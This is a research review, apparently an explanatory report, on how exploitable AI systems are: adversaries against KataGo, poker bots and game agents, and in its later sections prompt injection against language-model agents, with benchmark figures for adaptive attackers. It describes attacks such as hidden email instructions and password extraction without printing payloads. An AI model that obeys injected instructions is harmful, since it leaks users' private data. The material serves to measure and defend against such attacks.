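The original adversary, which had never played against the transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 steps. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 steps. The transformer misjudged rings even on a board of 11 by 11 lines. These results are good evidence that convolution isn't the cause, or at least not the only one, though Tseng and colleagues allow that a much deeper transformer might do better. The results don't reliably show how much computation an attack needs. The adversary's extra training took fewer GPU-days than training the transformer, but with its earlier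 training included, the adversary used more than four times as much computation as the transformer.

A mixed design has had more encouraging results. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional and transformer layers and compared the resulting network with a purely convolutional one, training both on the same million human games. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the mixed network cut the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. It was also stronger, winning 61% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 54% for the convolutional one. But the 24 games are fixed, so they don't test the network against new attacks, and the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested also did well against old ones.

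### What the defences bought

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply:

| KataGo version | Attacker | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original adversary | 97% at 4,096 steps | 72% at 10 million |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring adversary | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | Oblong-ring adversary | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
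| After nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | New, bamboo joints | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| After nine rounds | New, opening passes | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 |

The original KataGo still lost most of its games with ten million steps of search. The hardened version won most of its games against every attacker with 65,536 steps, less than a hundredth as many.

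Tseng and colleagues suspect that the defensive training also left attackers fewer options. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original adversary's shapes varied.

With little search, though, the hardened program was no harder to attack than the original. The bamboo-joint adversary won over 60% of games at 256 steps after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the original KataGo. It then improved slowly and levelled off. The defence therefore gives real protection to operators who can run deep search on every move, but little to those who need quick answers.

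The low win rates at 4,096 steps are only lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search, so a flat training curve doesn't prove that an attacker has reached its limit. In this case a better attack did exist, since the last adversary in the series won 59% of its games against the same program at the same setting.

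### Self-play or rare shapes?

With convolution mostly ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may stop exploring and settle on a way of judging groups that fails on rings.

They reached this explanation by elimination. They did not test it directly, which would require training a strong Go program by another method and then attacking it. For that method, they suggest either PSRO, which trains new strategies against a growing population of earlier ones, or DeepNash, which approximates unexploitable play in the board game Stratego. They also leave open the possibility that the fault lies in deep learning more generally.

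The experiment by Ju and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that self-play is necessary for the weakness. Their convolutional network learned from human games, and the attack still had a 70% chance of success against it. Human games rarely contain rings either, so a shortage of rings in the training data might be enough to produce the weakness. But their networks were small, and a small network might misjudge rings for other reasons.

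Wu also emphasises rare shapes. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview published in March 2026, he gives the example of eyes, which are empty points enclosed by a group. A group with two real eyes can't be captured. A common rule of thumb is that an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This usually works, but a ring-shaped group can live with two eyes that look false by this rule. People are sometimes fooled at first, but understand once someone explains it. Wu thinks a network applies what it learned from ordinary groups to these rings, and needs many examples to correct the error.

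If that is right, the variety of possible rings is a serious problem for any defence that works by adding examples. The ring can be large or small, the group inside it can have few or many liberties, and several other groups may be racing to capture each other at the same time. The adversaries in the nine rounds differed in exactly these details. A person who knows how to beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo had to learn each variation more or less separately.

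Tseng and colleagues still think that training on enough different attacks might produce a fully robust program, if someone finds a much more efficient way to generate them. They also suggest a defence that updates the program while the attacker is still learning to beat it. Unlike KataGo, such a program could learn between games. Neither idea has been tested in Go yet.

### KataGo since 2024

Wu and other contributors have continued the repairs. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specialised versions, mentions work on blind spots through 2025. It also warns that Go networks in general are weaker in positions with very large groups or capturing races. In the 2026 interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But he called the underlying research problem "still unsolved", because the network will still misjudge some combinations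 of ring and surrounding groups.

KataGo has become stronger at ordinary play. Its training log records a strong new network in March 2026 and a larger one in April, but no general fix for cyclic attacks. According to its release notes, version 1.16.5 added experimental support for training transformers in May, and the project released transformer networks around August. AI Sensei, which sells KataGo analysis, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the analysis is significantly stronger, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights.

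Apparently no one has published an attempt to train a new adversary against these networks. They may well resist the known attacks, since they are stronger and follow years of training with added ring positions. But the May 2024 network also resisted the known attacks, and an adversary trained for another 293 GPU-days beat it.

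## Is Go a special case among games?

Go was not the first game in which a weak player beat a strong program. Three years before the attack on KataGo, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained attackers against simulated robots (*Adversarial Policies*, 2019), and some of the attackers won without standing up.

### Robots that fell over

In one game that Gleave and colleagues studied, a two-legged runner tries to cross a finish line and a two-legged blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained against old versions of its opponent for at least 680 million time steps. They kept the runner fixed and trained an adversary against it for 20 million time steps. The adversary dropped to the ground in a contorted pose and never learned to block, but the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of games, while a normal blocker won 47%.

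Blockers that went limp or moved at random won less than 1% of games, so never having seen an opponent on the floor does not by itself explain why the runner lost to the adversary. Gleave and colleagues then blinded the runner by fixing its reading of the opponent's position at a typical starting value. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games but lost to the normal blocker in 78%. The adversary was therefore exploiting the same observations that helped the runner in ordinary games.

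The attack did not always work. In a sumo game, where a robot loses by falling, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents. The attack also did poorly in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are safer when the opponent controls less of what they observe, and the four-legged robots have fewer joints to observe. They may also be harder to topple.

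Retraining the runner cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but a new adversary then won at least as often as the first. The new adversary had to trip the runner by lying in its path, so the retraining did seem to remove the original weakness.

These robots had never beaten skilled humans at anything, so mediocre training could explain their defeats. Poker programs with good competition records are a harder test.

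### A lower bound for poker

The main game in poker research is heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. Two players each hold two private cards, share up to five public ones, and may bet any amount up to what they have left. The big blind is a forced opening bet, and researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 of these units per hand.

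A simpler version of poker with fixed bet sizes has about 10^14 decision points, and a program called Cepheus essentially solved it in 2015. The no-limit game has more than 10^160, so its programs worked on a reduced game that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. They computed near-perfect play for it, then matched each real situation to the closest one in the reduced game.

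Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built an attacker called local best response to measure what this shortcut cost. The attacker has access to the program's strategy, meaning the probability of each action with each possible hand. It starts by treating all the program's possible hands as equally likely and updates those probabilities after every action. It then chooses its own action as if nobody would bet again. Calling, for example, is worth

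U(call) = w × pot − (1 − w) × cost of calling

where w is the chance of winning if the hand is played out. For a raise, the attacker also counts the chance that the program folds immediately. It picks the most valuable action, or folds if none is worth more than zero. This is crude, but it is legal poker, so a perfect attacker must win at least as much on average.

In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, fewer than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand separated the top three programs in their matches. Lisý and Bowling tested the programs that came second and third, along with two older ones from the University of Alberta. All four lost more than 3,180 thousandths per hand, over four times the cost of folding every time. The third-placed program, Act1, was less exploitable than Slumbot, which had beaten it. (The winner's developers could not take part before the deadline, but Lisý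 and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable too.)

Local best response can also miss a weakness completely. Against a program that did not group hands, it lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand when it used only the program's own bet sizes, although an exact best response under the same restriction would have won 90. With many more bet sizes, it won 2,403. A low result is therefore poor evidence that a program is safe. A high result does show that a weakness exists, but a human opponent, who can't look up the program's strategy, might take a long time to find it.

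### What an equilibrium guarantees

In January 2017, the program Libratus beat four professional specialists at this game by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. They played 120,000 hands over 20 days for a $200,000 prize pool. According to Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built it, Libratus also began with a reduced game, but used it mainly for the early rounds. Later in a hand, it computed a more detailed strategy for the current situation, including the exact amount the opponent had bet. The new strategy was meant to leave the opponent no better off than under the original plan, whatever cards they held. In poker games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, this method left the program less than a tenth as exploitable as when it rounded the bet to a size in the reduced game.

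Libratus also used the professionals' search for weaknesses to improve. Each night it computed responses to bet sizes that they had used often and that were far from any it had planned for. It did not try to exploit the professionals' habits, because that would have made it exploitable too.

A change can improve a program's test scores while making it less robust. For example, deleting a poker program's rarely chosen actions tends to improve its results against opponents that don't adjust, but it also makes the program more predictable and so more exploitable. With this change, an early version of Libratus went from losing 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the 2016 competition winner to winning 18, though both figures are within the margin of error. Brown and Sandholm mostly left the change out, and the final Libratus did not use it in the last two betting rounds.

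Libratus is based on the theory of Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is perfect play, so it cannot lose on average if the game favours neither side or the players swap sides. An approximation has a weaker guarantee. Brown and Sandholm prove that if their estimates of what the opponent can win in the later part of a hand are off by at most Δ, recomputing that part leaves the whole strategy at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best possible recomputation would. Their proof does not cover errors in the early rounds.

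With more than two players, even an exact equilibrium strategy may lose. Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be far from everyone else. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If three players each choose their spot from a different equilibrium, they probably won't be evenly spaced, and some could do better by moving. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because strategies taken from different equilibria still form an equilibrium together.

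Their six-player program, Pluribus, therefore had no such guarantee, but it still beat professionals. Over 10,000 hands against five of them at a time, it won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. When one professional at a time faced five copies of Pluribus, it won 32 thousandths per hand over another 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 15. Pluribus never adapted to its opponents. In the first format, each player kept the same alias for all 12 days, so the professionals could study its habits. This is decent evidence that people cannot easily exploit Pluribus, but 10,000 hands gave them little time to find an obscure weakness.

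### Exploiters in StarCraft

StarCraft II is a war game in which players build bases and armies in real time, seeing only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes how DeepMind trained its program AlphaStar to play it. The team worried that with simple self-play, the program would keep learning to beat its latest version while forgetting how to beat older ones.

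Their solution was a league of programs. The main agents, which were the ones DeepMind wanted to use, played against themselves and past members of the league. In many of these games, the chance of meeting a given opponent was proportional to

(1 − p)^k

where p is the main agent's chance of beating that opponent and k sets how strongly the hardest opponents are favoured. An opponent the agent always beat got no games. The league also included "main exploiters", which trained only to beat the main agents. Once an exploiter had succeeded, or had run out of time, the league kept a copy and reset the exploiter to a network that imitated human players, so that it could look for something new.

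The exploiters were adversarial policies built into training, and they did not have to be good at StarCraft in general. The weighting kept the main agents from ignoring a rare but effective attack for the sake of a good average. The exploiters' performance fell as training went on, which suggests that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit.

AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. But it played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation did not directly measure how well it would do against people who could play it repeatedly. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher quoted by Garisto (2019), thought it was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen. Some uncommon counter-strategies later worked against it.

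### OpenAI Five meets the public

OpenAI ran the missing test with OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team game Dota 2. Two teams of five each defend a base and try to destroy the other team's. OpenAI Five learned by playing 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, in two straight games that used only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

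Five days later, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five to see whether creative play could consistently exploit it. Over four days it played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them, counting as wins the 3,140 games that the humans abandoned (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Without those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

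The 42 losses were very unevenly spread. Twenty-nine teams won at least once, but one team won ten games, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). ONE Esports reports that this team won the ten games in a row and kept using one strategy, split-pushing, in which players attack different parts of the map at once. If every team had a 0.6% chance of winning each game, a run of ten wins would practically never happen. Berner and colleagues note that OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, so an opponent that refused to gather in one place may have kept it from playing to its strength.

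The 99.4% win rate is a fair estimate of how OpenAI Five did against the people who played it that weekend, but it would have been a bad forecast for a second weekend if other teams had copied the winning strategy. In 2019, before DeepMind published AlphaStar's final results, Brown and Sandholm wrote that people had learned to beat both the Dota 2 and StarCraft programs as they gained experience against them. They suggested this may be because neither training method was guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium.

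Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and often break them, is even further from the two-player games that the guarantee covers. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) notes in its history of game-playing AI that Cicero, a program that combined a language model with strategic reasoning, reached human-level performance at Diplomacy. Matching people at the game requires handling opponents who scheme, but it doesn't show how Cicero would do against players who had studied how Cicero plays.

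### Do the circles disappear at the top?

If the more skilled player usually wins a game, exploitable programs should become rarer as programs improve. Improvement may not help if the game has many cycles like rock-paper-scissors, in which each strategy beats one rival and loses to another. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues argue in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) that self-play produces steadily stronger programs only in games where skill mostly decides the winner. In games with many cycles, it isn't clear what "stronger" should mean, because the answer depends on the opponent. The researchers propose training a varied population of programs, and their method beat the alternatives in two resource-allocation games with many cycles.

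*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) is more optimistic about the games people actually play. It pictures a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is skill and width is how much room there is for circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The middle is wide because there are many ways to be mediocre, and the shape narrows to a point as play approaches perfection. The paper applies this picture to chess, Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2, and argues that many of game theory's textbook games have a different shape and may be poor guides for AI research.

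The two papers disagree less than this suggests. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* shows that games with many moves contain extremely long circles, and it too recommends training on varied populations. They disagree mainly about whether a program can escape the circles by getting better.

KataGo's defeat does not refute the spinning top, because KataGo may be a long way from perfect play. But it weakens the inference that a program better than every human must be near the narrow tip. The circle of wins that includes KataGo, professionals and amateurs also spans a huge range of ordinary skill, so exploitability isn't limited to players of similar strength. The spinning top is a claim about all possible strategies, and it doesn't show how high up a particular program sits.

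### Language models at the table

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used Game Arena, a platform for contests between language models, to test the leading models of February 2026. The models played chess, heads-up no-limit poker and Werewolf, in which eight players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The poker contest had 900,000 hands, and the models played each set of cards from both sides to reduce the effect of luck.

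| Model | Chess rating (lowest-rated model = 0) | Poker winnings, big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |

The best chess player came eighth of ten at poker, though it and Gemini 3 Flash did best at Werewolf. Poker results also depended on the opponent. GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin but won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents but came third because of big wins over weak ones.

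The models could adapt a little within each block of 100 hands, because they had a full record of the block's earlier hands, including the opponent's cards. But each block started afresh, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues did no fine-tuning, so no model could train against a fixed rival. The poker contest therefore measured average performance against a pool of opponents, including any gains from what a model learned within 100 hands. *PokerSkill* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, over at least 5,000 hands each against a poker program called GTOWizard. Playing one strong program also differs from facing an attacker built to beat the model.

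*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested language models in matching pennies, a much simpler game than Go. Two players each choose one of two sides, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The prizes were unequal, so the best plan was to randomise in uneven proportions. The experiment used half of a model's answers to choose the opponent's best reply, then scored that reply on the other half. Across six models, the opponent earned between 16% and 56% more than it would in equilibrium.

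When the models could use a randomiser, the gain fell to 14% or less, and for Claude Haiku 5.5 it disappeared. Much of the weakness therefore came from a failure to randomise, which a simple tool can largely fix. The author chose this analysis after reading the models' replies, and the six models did not include the strongest available, but the result still measures exploitability.

### What the robust programs have in common

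Cepheus has the best claim to robustness, because its game is small enough for researchers to calculate how much a perfect opponent could win against the program. In larger games, aiming for an equilibrium is not enough to make a program robust. The programs that Lisý and Bowling tested aimed for one, but they came near it only in a simplified version of the game, and most of their measured weakness came from treating different hands as the same. Libratus did most of its final calculations without that shortcut.

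A program's assumptions about its opponent also matter. When Pluribus looks ahead, it lets each player choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand, which discourages plans that work only if nobody reacts. KataGo and OpenAI Five trained mostly against opponents that played as they did. AlphaStar's exploiters partly compensated for this problem in a game where nobody could compute an equilibrium, but they could expose the main agents only to attacks they had found.

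The repairs also differed. Libratus filled a gap with a strategy computed to hold up against any opponent, whereas the retrained robots learned from examples of one attack and then lost to another. Libratus's kind of repair depends on two players with opposed interests and a game with known rules that a computer can solve piece by piece.

None of these comparisons isolates a single cause, and the programs did not face equally determined opponents. The attack on KataGo took about a million games to find. Libratus played the professionals for 120,000 hands, so its victory is much better evidence of how it performs against humans than of how it would perform against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

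## How much worse do language-model agents do when an attacker can learn?

An AI agent that sorts email or browses the web reads text written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in that text to make the agent do what the attacker wants, such as forwarding its user's private messages.

As in Go, nobody can compute a best response, so researchers run attacks and report an attack success rate. Some researchers count the share of attempts that work, and others the share of contests in which at least one of several attempts works. If 1% of attempts against an agent work, it can still lose most of its contests when each one allows a hundred attempts.

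### Fifteen tries against three models

Devina Jain, David Hartmann and Chuan Li built the benchmark in *Adaptive Adversaries* to measure what an attacker can discover during the test. In each of its 21 scenarios, the defending model has a job, and the attacker controls part of what the model reads. In one, the model assesses vendors, and the attacker writes one answer in a vendor's questionnaire. The attacker wins if that vendor's security score is 70 or more. In another, a coding assistant has a previous user's password in its context, and the attacker tries to get the assistant to reveal it.

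The attacker is also a language model. It has up to 15 rounds, and after each one it sees the defender's reply and the result of an automatic check. The defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles in every combination, with five contests per scenario and pairing, for a total of 945.

In the first round, attackers never beat Opus or GPT-5.4, and they beat Gemini in 1.0% of contests. Within 15 rounds they had beaten Opus in 7.9%, GPT-5.4 in 9.5% and Gemini in 16.8%, and the rates were still rising.

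This rise is probably larger than it would be in ordinary work, because Jain and colleagues, while revising the scenarios, looked for tasks on which attacks could succeed over several rounds. The defending models had no working tools, so when an attacker won, the model had written something it shouldn't have but hadn't moved any money.

### Repetition or learning?

An attacker with 15 tries will do better than an attacker with one, even if it learns nothing. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

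1 − (1 − p)^k

Here (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k tries fail. With p = 1% and k = 15, the chance of at least one success is 14%, so repetition alone can produce a rise like the one in the benchmark.

The last column below applies the formula to the first-round success rate for all three defenders together, which was 3 in 945.

| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three | Repetition alone |
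|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% | 3.1% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% | 4.7% |

Repetition at that rate would explain less than half of the final 11.4%. But the rate is estimated from only three successes, and the true first-round rate could be as high as 0.9%. Fifteen tries at 0.9% would give about 13%, enough to account for all of the 11.4%.

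The formula also assumes that every scenario is equally easy to attack. If some are easy and others nearly impossible, the early attempts succeed on the easy ones and only the hard ones remain, so further attempts add less than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred.

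To separate the effect of learning from that of repeated tries, Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios. All the attackers had 15 tries, but only half could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies. Attackers with this record won 13 of 36 contests, while those without it won none of their 36. That result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10%, so repetition may help, but repetition alone can't explain 13 wins.

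Why the record helps is less certain. An attacker without one can't study the defender's replies, but it also can't see what it has already tried, so it may keep repeating similar attempts. Some of the benefit could therefore come from trying more varied attacks rather than from learning about the defender. The benefit also depended on the attacker. With a record, Opus won 11 of its 18 contests, while GPT-5.4 won only 2 of its 18.

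Memory can help the defender too. In a separate experiment with Opus as the attacker, defenders that started afresh each round lost 57.4% of contests (31 of 54), while defenders that remembered earlier rounds lost 31.5% (17 of 54). Most of the improvement came from one scenario, in which the model extracts action items from a meeting transcript. Losses in that scenario fell from 13 of 18 to 1. They fell from 13 to 11 in the password scenario and stayed at 5 in a scenario about accepting a conference paper. The attacker's instructions still described a defender without memory, which may have handicapped the attacker. But when the instructions were written for a defender that remembers, the attacker won only 8 of 54 contests.

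### The safest model depends on the test

Over all 21 scenarios, Opus and GPT-5.4 look about equally safe, because the gap between 7.9% and 9.5% could easily be due to chance. The models have different weaknesses, though. In the password scenario, attackers beat Opus in 9 of 15 contests and each of the other models in 1. In the conference-paper scenario, they beat Gemini in 8 of 15 and the others in none.

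With so few contests, the most striking gaps could be flukes, so Jain and colleagues reran these two scenarios with 60 contests per defender. Opus revealed the password in 30 of the 60, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. Gemini wrongly accepted the paper in 26, GPT-5.4 in 1 and Opus in none. These two reversals are therefore unlikely to be flukes, but most of the other differences between scenarios are still based on 15 contests per model.

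The choice of attacker mattered at least as much as the choice of defender. Opus won 16.8% of its contests as the attacker, Gemini won 12.1%, and GPT-5.4 won 5.4%. A developer who tested only with GPT-5.4 would have found far fewer problems. Language models sometimes refuse to write attacks, so a low success rate can also reflect refusals.

Even the scoring rule can change how the models rank. Under a broader check for forbidden text anywhere in the reply, the attackers' wins rise from 108 to 152, including 48 against Opus and 34 against GPT-5.4. In some of the added cases, though, the reply only repeats text the attacker supplied.

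*Adaptive Adversaries* also compares resistance to attack with performance on ordinary tasks. In an open competition, 20 teams wrote defensive software around the same small model, gpt-oss-20b. Attackers won 5.7% of contests against the best-defended version and 32.2% against the worst. The organisers' basic version passed 97.1% of harmless tasks at the first attempt, slightly more than the best-defended version's 96.7%, but lost 29.6% of its contests. Across teams, the correlation between success on harmless tasks and losses to attackers was only 0.09. Most teams scored near the maximum on the harmless tasks, which left little room for a correlation to show, and some may have changed their software between the two tests. Still, the harmless-task score would have been almost no help in choosing a secure version.

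### Attacks written for another model

The first-round attacks in this benchmark were new, whereas evaluations commonly reuse a fixed set of attacks that worked against an earlier model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) criticises this practice.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) compared the two approaches directly. It tested seven agents on the same 1,024 tasks, first with fixed injections and then with an attacker that could revise each one, for up to 64 attempts in total. The fixed injections succeeded on between 0.5% and 4.0% of tasks. With revision, the rate was 30.7% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% against GPT-5.5 and between 78.8% and 95.4% against the other five. The results for four of the agents show how poorly the fixed test predicted the adaptive one:

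| Agent | Fixed injection | Revised, within 64 attempts | 64 independent tries at the fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 85% |

GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5 looked safer than Sonnet 5 on the fixed injections, but Sonnet 5 was the safest by a wide margin against the revising attacker. The attack success rate against GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5 rose much more than repetition alone could explain, so the revised attacks must have been better than the originals. Repetition alone could have produced the smaller rise for Sonnet 5, so that result isn't evidence that the revisions helped.

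Attackers succeeded less often when their goal was more serious. Against Sonnet 5, attackers who only wanted to influence the agent's answer succeeded on 40.6% of tasks, while those who wanted the agent to change something in an application succeeded on 7.9%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.4% and 28.5%.

Fixed lists understate the risk partly because attacks often don't transfer from one model to another. Jain and colleagues replayed the input sequences from 62 contests that attackers had won. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the same model, but in only 12% of trials against the other two models. Transfer also depended on direction, as attacks found on GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks found on Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. A list collected from other models can therefore make one agent look weak and another look safe, depending on which models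 the attacks came from.

Published defences also do much worse against attackers who adapt to them. Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked twelve defences, most of them with reported attack success rates near zero. They tuned their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most. The success rate against one defence rose from a reported 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96%, and against one of the more resistant defences it still reached 71%. The tests differed between defences, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

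The team also ran an online contest with over 500 human participants. In a selected set of scenarios, an automated attack succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours the humans, since a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. But the result still means that even a strong automated attack, like the trained attackers in Go, gives only a lower bound on how vulnerable an agent is.

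Progent, a defence that works mostly outside the language model by checking the agent's actions against fixed rules, may be an exception. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent's developers attacked one part of it adaptively and reported that the attacks succeeded only about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. This is encouraging, but the developers designed those attacks themselves, and many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked safe in their developers' own tests.

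### What developers report

AI companies now publish injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, contains results for both fixed attacks and a trained attacker.

The fixed attacks come from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public attack competitions. It selected 1,804 attacks that had worked against several models. For the other test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios. It then ran the attacker unchanged against newer Claude models, with 200 attempts per scenario. The "probes" in the table are extra safeguards that scan incoming text for injections.

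| Model | Fixed attacks: 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | Trained attacker: share of attempts | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts | Same, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 9.7% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the fixed attacks but worse against the trained attacker. The order also reverses when counting only single attempts, so the larger number of attempts doesn't fully explain the reversal. But the two tests use different tasks. On the coding part of the fixed test, attackers beat Fable 5.1 only 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts.

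The Fable 5.1 figures also combine results from two models. When a safety filter blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, may answer instead, and this happened in about half of the coding runs on the fixed test. The blogger paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests ran on the older model. If that includes the coding test, the 31 broken scenarios show the risk to the product's users but provide little evidence about the new model.

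The probes cut the success rate of attempts against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, from 9.3% to 2.1%. But the number of scenarios with at least one success fell by less than half, because an attacker with 200 tries needs only one to succeed.

A fixed test can also become outdated quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September card reports 4.8%, with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The handling of blocked requests may also have changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase. Anthropic also leaves out models that competitors had targeted directly, since those models do worse on attacks tailored to them. This makes the comparison fairer, but the remaining figures all describe models that the attackers had no chance to study.

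Attack success rates vary greatly with the type of work. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attacks on a coding agent failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Allowing 200 attempts raised the success rate to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. For browser agents, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment, and improved safeguards cut the share of attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%.

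Opus 5 later reached a 0% attack success rate across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. That is progress, but how much depends on how the attacks were developed. In the browser test for Fable 5.1, Anthropic developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then reused them on newer models. If the Opus 5 test worked the same way, its 0% result shows resistance to attacks developed against an older model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes.

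### How many tries does a real attacker get?

Anthropic calls its own adaptive tests deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how the target has set up its agent, and each further attempt makes detection more likely. On this view, a success after 200 attempts on a known scenario is weak evidence of what a criminal could do.

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computing power it takes to break. They argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of graphics chips can break it in a day. This is the right standard for someone who claims to have solved the problem. Someone estimating losses over the next year also needs to know how many attackers will use that much computing power, which neither the system card nor the Nasr paper measures.

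A rate limit reduces k, the number of tries. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, a limit of three rounds would have cut the attackers' success rate from 11.4% to 3.7%. An account ban also reduces k by ending the series early, and the attacker loses whatever the account was worth. Both measures require the company to recognise that the attempts come from the same person, and an attacker with many accounts can divide the attempts among them.

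Injection is also harder to limit than ordinary misuse, because the attacker may not need an account and can put the hostile text in an email or on a web page. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which would compromise every agent that follows its instructions. If each agent independently had a 0.1% chance of obeying, the chance of at least one success would be 63%, even though each agent saw only one attempt. In practice, copies of the same model reading the same email will tend to fail or resist together, so the attacker is less likely to succeed at all but may compromise many agents at once.

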